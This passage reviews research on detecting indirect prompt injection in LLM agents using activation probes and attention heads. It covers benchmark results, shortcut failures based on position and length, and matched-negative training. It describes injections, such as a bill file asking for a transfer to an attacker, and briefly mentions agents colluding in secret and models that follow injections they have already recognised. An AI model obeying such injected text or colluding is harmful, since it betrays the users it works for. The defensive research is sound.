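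The probe multiplies each number h by its own weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A standard formula then turns the sum z into a probability p:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the activation had only two numbers, and the trained probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. After the model reads the newsletter with the stranger's paragraph, the activation is (2.0, 0.5). The sum is 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. Without the paragraph, the activation is (0.5, 1.5), the sum is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the version with the injection. On a graph with the two numbers as axes, the threshold is a straight line, and the probe flags every point on one side of it.

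Training finds the weights from labelled cases and leaves the language model unchanged. If the weights and the constant start at zero, every case gets a probability of 0.5. Each case then contributes a shift to the weights of (label − probability) × activation, where the label is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless case. In the example, the attack contributes 0.5 × (2.0, 0.5) = (1.0, 0.25), and the harmless case contributes −0.5 × (0.5, 1.5) = (−0.25, −0.75). The new weights are the average of the two, (0.375, −0.25), and the constant stays at zero because its shifts cancel out. After this one step, the attack gets a probability of 0.65 and the harmless case 0.45. Real training takes much smaller steps and repeats them over hundreds or thousands of cases.

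Researchers like linear probes partly because they are so limited. A large network could learn to detect injections from the activations even if the model had not already separated them from other text. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can do little more than pick up information that the model has already made easy to read. If a probe detects injections accurately, that is therefore evidence that the model already represents some difference between texts with and without them, although the difference may be something that merely accompanies injections.

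### Before and after reading the data

The main detectors use different internal signals, and as Gupta and Tembey point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), they do not all measure the same property.

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built TaskTracker to detect a change in what the model treats as its task. TaskTracker runs the model on the user's request alone, then on the request followed by the data, and records the last token's activation each time. It subtracts the first activation from the second, and a linear probe classifies the difference. The subtraction removes much of the information specific to the request, so the probe can work with requests it was not trained on. In both runs, a fixed template asks the model to list the requests it will carry out, but the model does not need to generate the list. In a smaller test on Mistral 7B, probes on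 single layers did just as well without the template.

The dataset has more than 500,000 examples. Most pair a question with a paragraph of text, and the attacked versions have a second task inserted at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. The training examples used ordinary inserted tasks, such as trivia questions. For testing, Abdelnabi and colleagues used programming tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks, and added longer harmless texts so that length alone would not reveal the attacks.

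A probe on the best layer's activations reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of the six models tested, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. A probe on the first layer reached only 0.62 to 0.83. On Llama 3 70B, the AUROC peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 by the last layer. Using only 5% of the training examples still gave an AUROC of 0.9986.

One of their tests measured whether a probe can tell an injected question from a harmless one, which matters for false alarms. The attacked texts contained a question for the model to answer, and the harmless texts contained the same kind of question as part of the prose, as when an author raises a question and then answers it. On Phi-3 3.8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.62 at the first layer, 0.58 at layer 7, and at least 0.989 from layer 15 onwards. Activations in the later layers evidently differ depending on whether a question is put to the model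 or is only part of the text. This difference does not solve the problem of false alarms on helpful instructions, because those do address the agent. In the AlignSentinel comparison, TaskTracker had the highest false-positive rate on tool outputs.

The probe's AUROC was also lower on less uniform data. It was 0.934 on a private collection of about 13,000 items, including emails, code and documents of more than 10,000 tokens. The first version of Prompt Guard scored 0.728 on the same items. After Abdelnabi and colleagues retrained the probe on similar data, it reached 0.989.

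Abdelnabi and colleagues also built a version that measures the distance between the two activations after a small trained network has processed them. When they fed Mixtral 8x7B a text word by word, the distance began to grow where the injection started and kept growing as the model read more of it. Software might use this pattern to find the injected passage and delete only that. The researchers say they do not know what the activations capture. They suggest that the signal in early layers may reflect where instructions sit in the text more than what the instructions mean.

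### Attention moving away from the user's request

For each token, the attention scores of one head add up to 1, so each score is a share of that head's attention. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that an injection shifted some heads' attention at the last token of the prompt from the user's instruction to the injected one. Attack styles that succeeded more often produced a larger shift.

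Their detector, also called Attention Tracker, measures the share of attention that a few selected heads give to the user's instruction. The average over m heads is the focus score:

focus score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m

where each a is one head's total attention to the instruction. A low score indicates an injection.

To select the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a very simple injection added. A head qualifies if its average attention to the instruction on the clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, is higher than its average on the injected copies, plus four standard deviations. For example, a head that averages 0.60 on clean sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on injected copies, with a standard deviation of 0.04, qualifies because 0.60 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.48 is more than 0.20 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.36. In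 Llama 3 8B, only 0.3% of heads passed, about three out of 1,024. Using these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset's public dataset, compared with 0.821 using all the heads.

The AUROC across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters was 0.97 to 0.99 on the deepset data and 0.99 to 1.00 on 2,000 cases from the benchmark by Liu, Jia and colleagues. Neither dataset had been used to develop the method, so Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads would work on other data.

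*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested this conclusion with the same five models. It also introduced an alternative called AttnDA, which uses every head. AttnDA gives more weight to heads whose attention differs more between attacked and harmless inputs, and less weight to heads whose attention varies a lot within each group. The table gives each method's average AUROC over the five models, first when it learned only from the 30-sentence type of data, then when it learned from part of the dataset used in the test.

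| Test | Attention Tracker, simple sentences | AttnDA, simple sentences | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker's original result held up on deepset, but on AgentDojo the method performed close to chance, even after learning from AgentDojo examples. Differences in how attention heads respond to attacks explain part of this failure. In Qwen2 1.5B, nearly all the useful heads attended less to the user's instruction when a deepset prompt contained an attack, but on AgentDojo, 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction. Attention Tracker discards such heads by design, whereas AttnDA can use them.

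The AgentDojo figures come from only 51 cases in two of its four applications, because longer conversations did not fit in the graphics chip's memory. The 95% confidence interval for AttnDA's 0.94 is 0.84 to 1.00. Memory is a practical problem for attention-based detectors in general. At 2,048 tokens, saving the attention shares of every head raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for a probe on hidden states. Kawasaki and Lee say a better implementation could reduce the memory needed to save attention shares.

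### Checking the data without the request

TaskTracker and Attention Tracker both use the user's request. Two other methods give the model only the data and test for signs of an instruction. They are simpler to run but, like a classifier that receives only the passage, they cannot distinguish an instruction that serves the user from one that does not.

*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstructDetector. The method takes the last token's hidden state and the gradients of the attention weights from middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and passes them to a small neural network with four hidden layers rather than a linear probe. The gradients measure how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on a given reply. That reply is always "Sure", which is a more natural response to an instruction than to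 an encyclopedia article.

The network learned from just 200 Wikipedia texts, half of them with an instruction inserted. The table gives its accuracy on 2,000 similar texts and on 2,000 news articles with instructions from a different source.

| Method | Wikipedia, same source of instructions | News, different source of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama asked directly | 56.35% | 44.65% |
| TaskTracker | 95.95% | 89.45% |
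| Fine-tuned language model | 99.05% | 91.70% |
| InstructDetector, hidden states only | 99.30% | 96.20% |
| InstructDetector, gradients only | 99.00% | 96.25% |
| InstructDetector, both | 99.60% | 96.90% |

The gradients add less than a percentage point in these two tests and require an extra backward pass to compute, so the hidden states alone would probably be enough for most operators. The method also works on a much smaller model: features from Llama 3.2 1B gave 97.50% and 92.55%. But encyclopedia and news articles rarely contain instructions of any kind, so we can learn little from these tests about how the method would handle manuals or a colleague's requests.

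PIShield is simpler still. It applies the linear probe described above, a logistic regression, to the last token's activation at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The developers used 20,000 texts, half with an inserted instruction. They trained a probe for each layer on four fifths of the texts and used the rest to choose the best layer. The texts included Wikipedia passages of up to 10,000 words.

On average, PIShield flagged 0.5% of harmless texts across six datasets and missed 1.4% of attacks across eight datasets. Its developers also ran the two methods that use the request.

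| Detector | False positives, short texts | False positives, long documents | Attacks missed, average | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0–1% | 0–2% | 1.4% | 0.033 |
| TaskTracker | 0–5% | 71–86% | 31.7% | 0.519 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98–99% | 55.3% | 0.038 |

Hung and colleagues had found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly, but in the *PIShield* comparison Attention Tracker flagged almost every long document, evidently because the score on harmless ones had fallen below the threshold. PIShield had an advantage because its training data included long texts. The attacks on long documents were also easier than usual to catch, since each document contained the injection three times. Still, the comparison suggests that a probe's training data should include documents as long as those the agent will read.

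### Eight models working as agents

The original tests of these four methods did not cover whole agent conversations, in which a model makes several tool calls and an injection may appear at any step. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight open models, ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo. Each time a model was about to write, they recorded its activations near the marker that opens its turn and labelled the recording positive if the latest tool output contained an injection.

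Like Kale and Vishwanath's label, this one records whether the model was exposed to an injection, not whether it followed the injection. Among runs with an injection, attacks succeeded in 24.1% for Qwen3-8B and 0.4% for GLM-5.2. A probe trained to detect successful attacks on GLM-5.2 would have had very few positive examples.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, used the opposite kind of label, based on whether the answer responded to the user's question or to the injected instruction. They put instructions into images, videos and audio recordings, and gave two models the correct answer to one or the other. Linear probes told the two cases apart with almost 100% accuracy at most layers. But the input already contained the answer when Lu and colleagues recorded the activations, so the probes may simply have recognised what kind of answer it was. This is easier than giving a warning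 before the model answers.

Dong and colleagues combined AgentDojo's four applications with six attack styles and four versions of the agent's system prompt. One attack style does not apply to one application, which leaves 92 settings. They planned 61,608 runs for each model except the largest, Kimi-K3, which had 14,796. They trained the probes on eight settings, which combined Slack and Workspace with two attack styles and two system prompts. The strictest test used 16 settings, which combined Banking and Travel with the other four attack styles and the other two system prompts. For GLM-5.2, the training set had 25,271 moments and this test set had 22,691, about a quarter of them positive.

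| Model | Parameters | Best layer | AUROC on the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 7 of 24 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34 of 36 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 of 32 | 0.934 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 billion | 20 of 24 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 18 of 64 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 53 of 60 | 0.951 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38 of 78 | 0.948 |
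| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 92 of 93 | 0.960 |

The table's 0.960 for Kimi-K3 comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.977, but 0.960 fits better with the other results in the appendix. With either figure, the smallest model has the highest score, and the signal does not depend on model size. As a baseline, Dong and colleagues scored the same activations using untrained probes with random weights. These had average AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.59, so an arbitrary weighted sum of the activations does not separate the two classes.

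Operators should expect somewhat lower scores than these, for three reasons. Dong and colleagues chose the best layer for each model by its score on the strictest test itself. They present this as a description of where the signal is strongest, and recommend that operators choose the layer on separate data. Two of the four new attack styles also share most of their wording with one of the training styles. Finally, some of the harmless cases are easy, such as the start of a conversation, before the model has read any tool output.

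### How much training, and where to read

The probes needed little training data. On Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909 on the strictest test. Variety in the training settings helped only slightly. When Dong and colleagues reduced the settings for GLM-5.2 from eight to one, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.944.

More complicated probes did worse. On four layers of Qwen3-8B, linear probes averaged 0.964, while one type of small neural network averaged 0.897. The network's extra capacity may have let it fit details of the training settings that did not carry over to the new ones.

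The choice of token mattered more. The best layers of Qwen3-8B gave AUROCs of 0.973 to 0.980 around the opening of the model's turn, 0.935 after the model had finished its reasoning, and 0.794 after it had written its tool call. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar decline, from at least 0.925 to 0.712. Reading the activations early also lets the operator intervene before the model makes the call.

The signal also fades as the conversation goes on. Dong and colleagues trained another set of probes on Qwen3-8B to detect whether an injection had appeared anywhere in the conversation so far. These probes had AUROCs of 0.874 to 0.932 across the tests, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for the probes trained to detect an injection in the latest tool output. An operator should therefore check the model after every tool output, because a single check at the end is more likely to miss an early injection.

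### Other benchmarks, languages and models

A probe trained on Qwen3-8B's AgentDojo runs also worked on two other benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.965 on a mixture of 4,285 moments from InjecAgent and 10,862 from AgentDyn. This is encouraging because agents in AgentDyn must follow helpful third-party instructions. However, the AUROC was calculated over the whole mixture, so it doesn't show how often the probe flagged those instructions.

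Dong and colleagues translated AgentDojo's messages and tool content into Chinese and repeated the experiment. A probe trained in English had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese. One trained in Chinese scored 0.953 in English and 0.976 in Chinese, and one trained on both languages scored 0.972 and 0.981. The probe therefore does not depend mainly on particular English words, although the translated benchmark keeps the same tasks and structure. Abdelnabi and colleagues had earlier tested TaskTracker on 500 injections in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Arabic. The distances it measured were a little smaller than for English injections but still well above those for harmless texts.

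A probe can detect exposure to an injection using the activations of a model other than the agent. When Qwen3-8B processed conversations that other models had produced, a probe on its activations detected exposure about as well as each model's own probe. An operator who can't access a closed model's activations could therefore run a small open model alongside it as a detector. This requires a separate pass over every conversation, whereas reading the agent's own activations adds almost no computation.

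Kawasaki and Lee found much weaker transfer. They trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states and tested every combination of their four datasets. Average AUROCs were 0.87 to 0.99 when training and test cases came from the same dataset, but the overall average was 0.58 when they came from different ones. For example, a probe trained on deepset's prompts scored 0.56 on AgentDojo.

Training set size cannot fully explain the gap, because Dong and colleagues reached 0.909 with 256 examples, fewer than deepset's 546. The kind of data probably matters more. Deepset's examples are short, single prompts, whereas Dong and colleagues trained on agent conversations and tested on other agent conversations. Dong and colleagues also searched for the best layer, while Kawasaki and Lee used only the last, which was not the best in any of the eight models above. It is safer for an operator to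 train the probe on conversations from an agent similar to the one it will monitor.

### Does the signal come from instruction training?

To build an agent's model, developers first pretrain a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and use tools. The signal might appear only during post-training, when the model learns what an instruction is for.

Dong and colleagues gave the same AgentDojo conversations, written out as plain text, to the base versions of two models. AUROC on the strictest test was similar before and after post-training: 0.964 and 0.976 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.945 and 0.934 for Qwen3.5-9B. In these models, pretraining alone produced a signal that a probe could detect.

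PIShield reached the opposite conclusion with Llama 3.1 8B. No layer of the base version gave good results, but several layers of the post-trained version did, and the paper argues that instruction training is critical. The two experiments differ in the model, the data and the measure. PIShield's probe reads the data without the user's request, so it has to find signs of an instruction. A probe on a whole conversation can also detect a mismatch between the injected text and the user's task, which a base model may represent just because the injected text is unexpected. PIShield also counts errors at a fixed threshold, which is a harder test than AUROC.

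## Do probes respond to the injection or to something that accompanies it?

Probes respond to both. Injected text makes a tool output longer, and in benchmarks it tends to appear at predictable points in the conversation and in a conspicuous format. A probe trained on the usual data learns to detect these features as well as the injected request, so it also flags harmless text that shares them. Adding well-chosen harmless examples to the training data removes most of these false alarms. How many attacks the improved probe catches in a new application still depends on the model and the threshold.

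### How a probe can pass a test on position alone

The activation that a probe reads can reflect how many tools the agent has called and how much text it has just read. If attacks differ from harmless cases in either of these ways, the probe can use that difference to tell them apart.

Suppose a test has 100 attacked conversations, each with four moments at which the agent is about to act. The agent has just read the injection at the third moment in 80 conversations and at the second moment in the other 20. The remaining 300 moments count as harmless. A detector that ignores the text, scoring every third moment 1 and every other moment 0, gives a high score to 80% of the attacks and to only 20 of the 300 harmless moments (6.7%). With ties counted as half, its AUROC is

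0.8 × 0.933 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.933) = 0.87

The detector gives the 100 attacks the same scores as the corresponding moments in conversations without an injection, and its AUROC on this comparison falls to 0.5.

Testing a probe on unfamiliar data may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Fomin found dataset-specific shortcuts in linear probes by leaving whole datasets out of training, but a cue that the training and test data share, such as position, raises the score on both.

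Probes for harmful requests can also depend on phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones with more than 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

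### One web agent with an AUC of 0.998

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined whether injection probes rely on shortcuts. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes text and images, on 80 recorded web-browsing tasks. At every step, the model received the recorded screenshot and the correct actions so far, so its own mistakes could not change what it read next. One step of each task contained an injection, either in a banner drawn over the screenshot, in the page's accessibility text (a description of the page for screen readers) or in a tool output. For each location, they used a separate linear probe to distinguish injected steps from clean ones.

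The test set had 20 tasks, with 20 injected steps and about 200 clean ones for each probe. The banner probe had an AUROC of 0.998. The probe for accessibility text had an AUROC of 0.705, and the probe for tool outputs had one of 0.771.

Li and colleagues then trained a classifier on four numbers: the step's position, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. This metadata baseline scored 1.000 on both kinds of injected text, because the last number is zero for every clean step and positive whenever the injection adds text. A classifier can therefore pass this test without any information about the text's content, although the baseline would not work as a detector because an operator has no clean version for comparison. The two text probes also failed a rough check against harmless text of similar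 length, both with AUCs of about 0.36.

The baseline reached only 0.614 on banners because text in an image adds almost nothing to the prompt's length. To find out what the banner probe had learned, Li and colleagues replaced the injected banner with three harmless ones at the same step and position.

| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of the injected banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
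| Injection | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated pages with a meaningless banner from clean pages as well as it separated pages with an injected banner, and it could not distinguish the two banners from each other. Its strong performance could therefore come mostly from the presence of a text banner. But it scored the injection higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, so it may also respond to some of the meaning.

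Li and colleagues had first tried a less careful control, using harmless banners that matched the injected ones in position but differed in colour, length and style. The probe barely separated steps with these banners from clean steps (AUC 0.537), so the control missed the problem and made the probe look specific to injections.

Li and colleagues think the 0.998 supports the claim that the probe distinguishes clean steps from steps with this kind of attack in this test, but not the claim that it detects malicious content. They also reject the conclusion that the probe ignores content, because they had only five harmless instructions and, with 20 test tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647. They added the metadata baseline and the three matched banners after seeing the headline score. They call any extension of their findings to other models and benchmarks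 a conjecture.

### Seven numbers instead of a model

Kale and Vishwanath ran a much larger test on six open models working as agents on AgentDojo. They first trained probes with the method of Dong and colleagues, whose probes had reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. In this standard method, the harmless cases come from other moments in the same attacked runs, so they differ from the attacks in position and length as well as in the injection.

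Their baseline uses seven numbers and no activations. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined. On the standard test, the baseline's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications from the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored only slightly higher, at 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

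When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same point in a run without the injection, the baseline fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It stayed above 0.5 because the injection still made the text longer.

A good score for the baseline does not prove that the probes use the same features. A test of this requires harmless cases that have those features but no injection.

### Five versions of the same bill

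In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a text file. Kale and Vishwanath stop the run just after the agent opens the file and vary only the text where the injection goes.

| Test case | What the agent finds in the file | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A formatted message in the user's name, asking for a transfer to the attacker's account | Yes |
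| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The ordinary bill, for a car rental costing 98.70 | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The same formatted message, but announcing that a planning review has moved to Friday | No |
| Harmless instruction | A sentence asking a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

If a probe flags the clean twin, it must be responding to something other than the injection, such as the point in the conversation. If it flags the look-alike but not the clean twin, it is probably responding to the formatting.

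The clean and attacked twins come from separate runs of the same tasks, so an agent could have behaved differently in the two runs before the injection arrived. Kale and Vishwanath checked this for four models by replaying the clean runs with the injections added. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the resulting prompt matched the attacked prompt token for token.

### Training on matched negatives

For each attack with the formatted message, Kale and Vishwanath then added two matched negatives to the training data, its clean twin and a harmless look-alike. They also added the other moments from clean runs, and plain-text versions of the attacks so that formatting alone would not reveal the label. These additions were small in the familiar applications, where each model's standard training data had roughly 17,000 to 24,000 moments. Kale and Vishwanath added about 450 to 580 each of twins, look-alikes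 and plain-text attacks, plus 611 to 779 moments from clean runs.

The table gives medians over the six models at a threshold of 0.5. "Familiar" means the training and test tasks differ but come from the same four applications. "New" means the probe was trained on two applications and tested on the other two.

| Measure | Standard probe, familiar | Matched negatives, familiar | Standard probe, new | Matched negatives, new |
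|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| AUROC, real attack against its clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The standard probe's AUROC of 0.87 against clean twins means it picks up part of the injection. But the other cues also raise its scores, enough to push most harmless cases over the threshold. False alarms on harmless instructions also fell, although none of the probes had been trained on such sentences.

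Kale and Vishwanath had also changed the classifier, from Dong and colleagues' training recipe to a logistic regression that penalises large weights. Trained on the standard data, the new classifier still flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications, so most of the improvement came from the added data. They also tested adding one kind of example at a time. Adding twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversation reduced them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but fixing both problems required both twins and look-alikes.

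The improvement carried over only partly to other formats. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack styles that had no look-alikes in the training data. In familiar applications, the probe flagged 49% of them, compared with 11% of look-alikes in the style it had trained on.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) also found that look-alikes were not enough when training probes to detect AI agents that secretly work together. One probe was trained on agents instructed to collude and on several kinds of harmless look-alike conversation, but it still mostly detected the instruction. The study therefore also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt, some of which colluded while others refused, so the probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart.

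### New applications

In new applications, the benefit of matched negatives varied by model. Kale and Vishwanath set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of clean twins and measured the share of attacks it caught. Matched negatives raised that share from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% for Qwen3-8B. It stayed at 91% for gpt-oss-20b and fell by four or five percentage points for the two Nemotron models. For Qwen3.5-9B, it rose only from 23% to 31%, although it had risen from 7% to 96% in familiar applications.

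Training on three applications instead of two changed the AUROC against clean twins by at most 0.04. For four of the six models, the agent ignored most of the attacks the probe missed. With Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the agent obeyed 8% of the attacks the probe missed and 49% of those it caught.

### Successful attacks and second checks

The table shows how each probe would perform as a first filter. It gives the number of second checks per million tool outputs and the share of successful attacks that the probe flags, assuming that 1% of outputs are attacks and that the second check catches every attack it receives. The figures are again medians, for the default threshold of 0.5 and for two thresholds that flag 1% of normal outputs.

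| Setting and threshold | Standard: checks | Standard: stopped | Matched negatives: checks | Matched negatives: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 0.5 | 315,000 | 100% | 74,000 | 99% |
| Familiar, 1% of training applications | 20,000 | 79% | 21,000 | 95% |
| Familiar, 1% of test application | 18,000 | 86% | 31,000 | 94% |
| New, 0.5 | 290,000 | 100% | 41,000 | 88% |
| New, 1% of training applications | 60,000 | 80% | 37,000 | 82% |
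| New, 1% of test application | 23,000 | 87% | 21,000 | 74% |

At the default threshold in familiar applications, checking would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with matched negatives, assuming one second per check.

The advantage is smaller at the stricter thresholds. Most of the rise from 79% to 95% came from the new classifier, which already stopped 91% of successful attacks when trained on the standard data. The figures are also based on only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model, and the difference from the standard probe was statistically clear for three of the six models. In new applications with thresholds set from their own traffic, the standard probe stopped more attacks, 87% compared with 74%, with similar drawbacks.

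A strict threshold hides much of the probe's partial dependence on position. When the threshold flags only 1% of normal tool outputs, most clean twins score below it and most successful attacks still score above it, so an operator could see few false alarms.

The formatting shortcut is easier to see in the false alarms. With the threshold from the training applications, the standard probe still flagged 22% of look-alikes in familiar applications and 52% in new ones, compared with 2% and 12% for the probe with matched negatives. The number of extra checks this causes depends on how often such text occurs in real traffic. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that if half of all normal outputs contained a harmless instruction, the same threshold in new applications would lead to 202,000 checks per million with the standard probe and 94,000 with matched negatives. They projected these figures from their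 test cases and did not measure real traffic.

A fixed threshold's false positive rate can also change between applications. When Kale and Vishwanath set a threshold to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the standard probes flagged 2% to 11% of normal outputs in new applications, and the probes with matched negatives flagged 1% to 7%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar problem with probes that predict whether an agent will carry out an injected task on AgentDojo. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases with a successful attack at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. For another probe, a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7%. Gao counted false alarms over ten attempts at each task, because a 5% rate per attempt would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts if the errors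 were independent.

Gao also calculates how much harmless data an operator needs to set a threshold. Even if the threshold is above every harmless score in the sample, the operator needs 59 independent cases to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. By the same formula, a rate of at most 1% requires 299 cases. Repeated moments from one task do not count as independent cases.

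### A filter that reads only the text

Matched negatives can also improve a detector that does not use activations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, it flagged 81% of look-alikes when trained on the standard data and 4% when trained with matched negatives. With the threshold from the training applications, the classifier trained with matched negatives stopped 100% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 95% for the probe.

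The text filter's threshold from the training applications worked poorly in new applications, where the filter stopped only 38% of successful attacks and the probe stopped 82%. With a threshold based on the new application's own traffic, the filter stopped 87% and the probe 74%. The probe was better at recognising plain-text attacks in both settings.

Word counts probably look more useful on AgentDojo than they would elsewhere, because the same attack styles appear in every application. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account in each application, which could help both detectors in familiar applications. The probe's AUROC against clean twins was still 0.92 in the new applications, which share none of these accounts with the training data. Kale and Vishwanath did not compare their probes with a trained text detector such as Prompt Guard.

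### Does more training data solve the problem?

Dong and colleagues argue that the shortcuts Li and colleagues found may result from small datasets. They trained probes on increasing numbers of examples and compared the AUROC on the training data with the AUROC on their strictest test, which used only new settings. The training score rose quickly with few examples while the test score lagged behind, but the gap narrowed as they added more. They take this as a sign that the probes relied less on shortcuts.

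This is good evidence against shortcuts that exist only in the training settings, such as the vocabulary of one application or the wording of one attack. It is weak evidence against cues that occur in both the training and test data. Position and length are such cues, since Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers also scored 0.91 to 0.96 in new applications. A probe that used only those cues would also have a small gap.

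Dong and colleagues' data include some runs without an injection, because an agent sometimes never opens the text that contains it. This happened in about 35% of runs with GLM-5.2. But these runs do not show the same moment with the injection removed, the kind of clean example that helped most in Kale and Vishwanath's experiments. The good results on InjecAgent and AgentDyn make it less likely that the probe depends on details of AgentDojo, but injections probably lengthen tool outputs in those two benchmarks too.

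Gupta and Tembey tested an adapted version of the probe on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts with the same layout. Its AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.683 on Gemma-4-26B, well below the original results. Shortcuts may explain part of the drop, but the test also used single prompts instead of agent conversations, and the harmless prompts contained different documents from the attacks.

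Kale and Vishwanath's comparison provides more direct evidence about training size. Their standard probes learned from about as many examples as Dong and colleagues' largest training sets for some models, using the same method, and still flagged 80% of clean twins. A few hundred examples of the right kind reduced these false alarms more than thousands of ordinary ones did.

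## Do activations show whether the model is treating data as a command?

Activations partly show whether a model is treating data as a command. Some signals are stronger when an injection is about to succeed, and others when the model is about to ignore it. Researchers have also changed whether agents obey injections by editing their activations. But editing a signal that a probe reads accurately may have little effect on behaviour, and a model can write in its reasoning that a text is an injection and then follow it.

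### Measuring separation from behaviour

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) defines how well a model separates instructions from data by moving a request from one to the other. Suppose an application asks for the sentiment of a news item, and someone adds a question about what a group of crows is called. The model should answer the question if it is in the instructions, but treat it as more text to rate if it is in the news item. A model that just joined its instructions and data would behave the same way in both cases.

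In the formal definition, s is the task, d is the data, x is the added request, and g(a, b) is the distribution of the model's replies to instructions a and data b. The separation score is the average of

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

over many combinations, where D measures how different two distributions are. This score is impossible to calculate exactly for a real model because there are too many possible replies. Zverev and colleagues therefore pair each request with a witness, a word that is very likely in a reply that answers the request and very unlikely otherwise. For the crow question, the witness is "murder".

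Suppose the witness appears in 900 of 1,000 replies when the request is in the instructions. If it is missing from 630 of those 900 cases when the request is in the data, the practical score is 630/900, or 70%. The score excludes the other 100 cases, so a model gets no credit for ignoring a question it could not have answered.

Zverev and colleagues built a dataset of 9,160 such cases, and none of the models they tested scored high. Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B, for example, rated the sentiment of the news item and then answered the crow question. Better prompts and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. The requests were harmless, so a model trained to resist attacks might do better against real injections than on this dataset.

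Word matching can also make a model look worse than it is, because a witness may occur inside a longer word, or the model may quote an injected instruction without following it. *SecOPD* (2026) notes both problems and therefore adds a language model as a judge.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a change to the model itself. An ordinary model gives a token the same embedding, or initial list of numbers, whether the token is in an instruction or in data. ASIDE uses a different embedding for each case, so the model represents instructions and data differently from the first layer.

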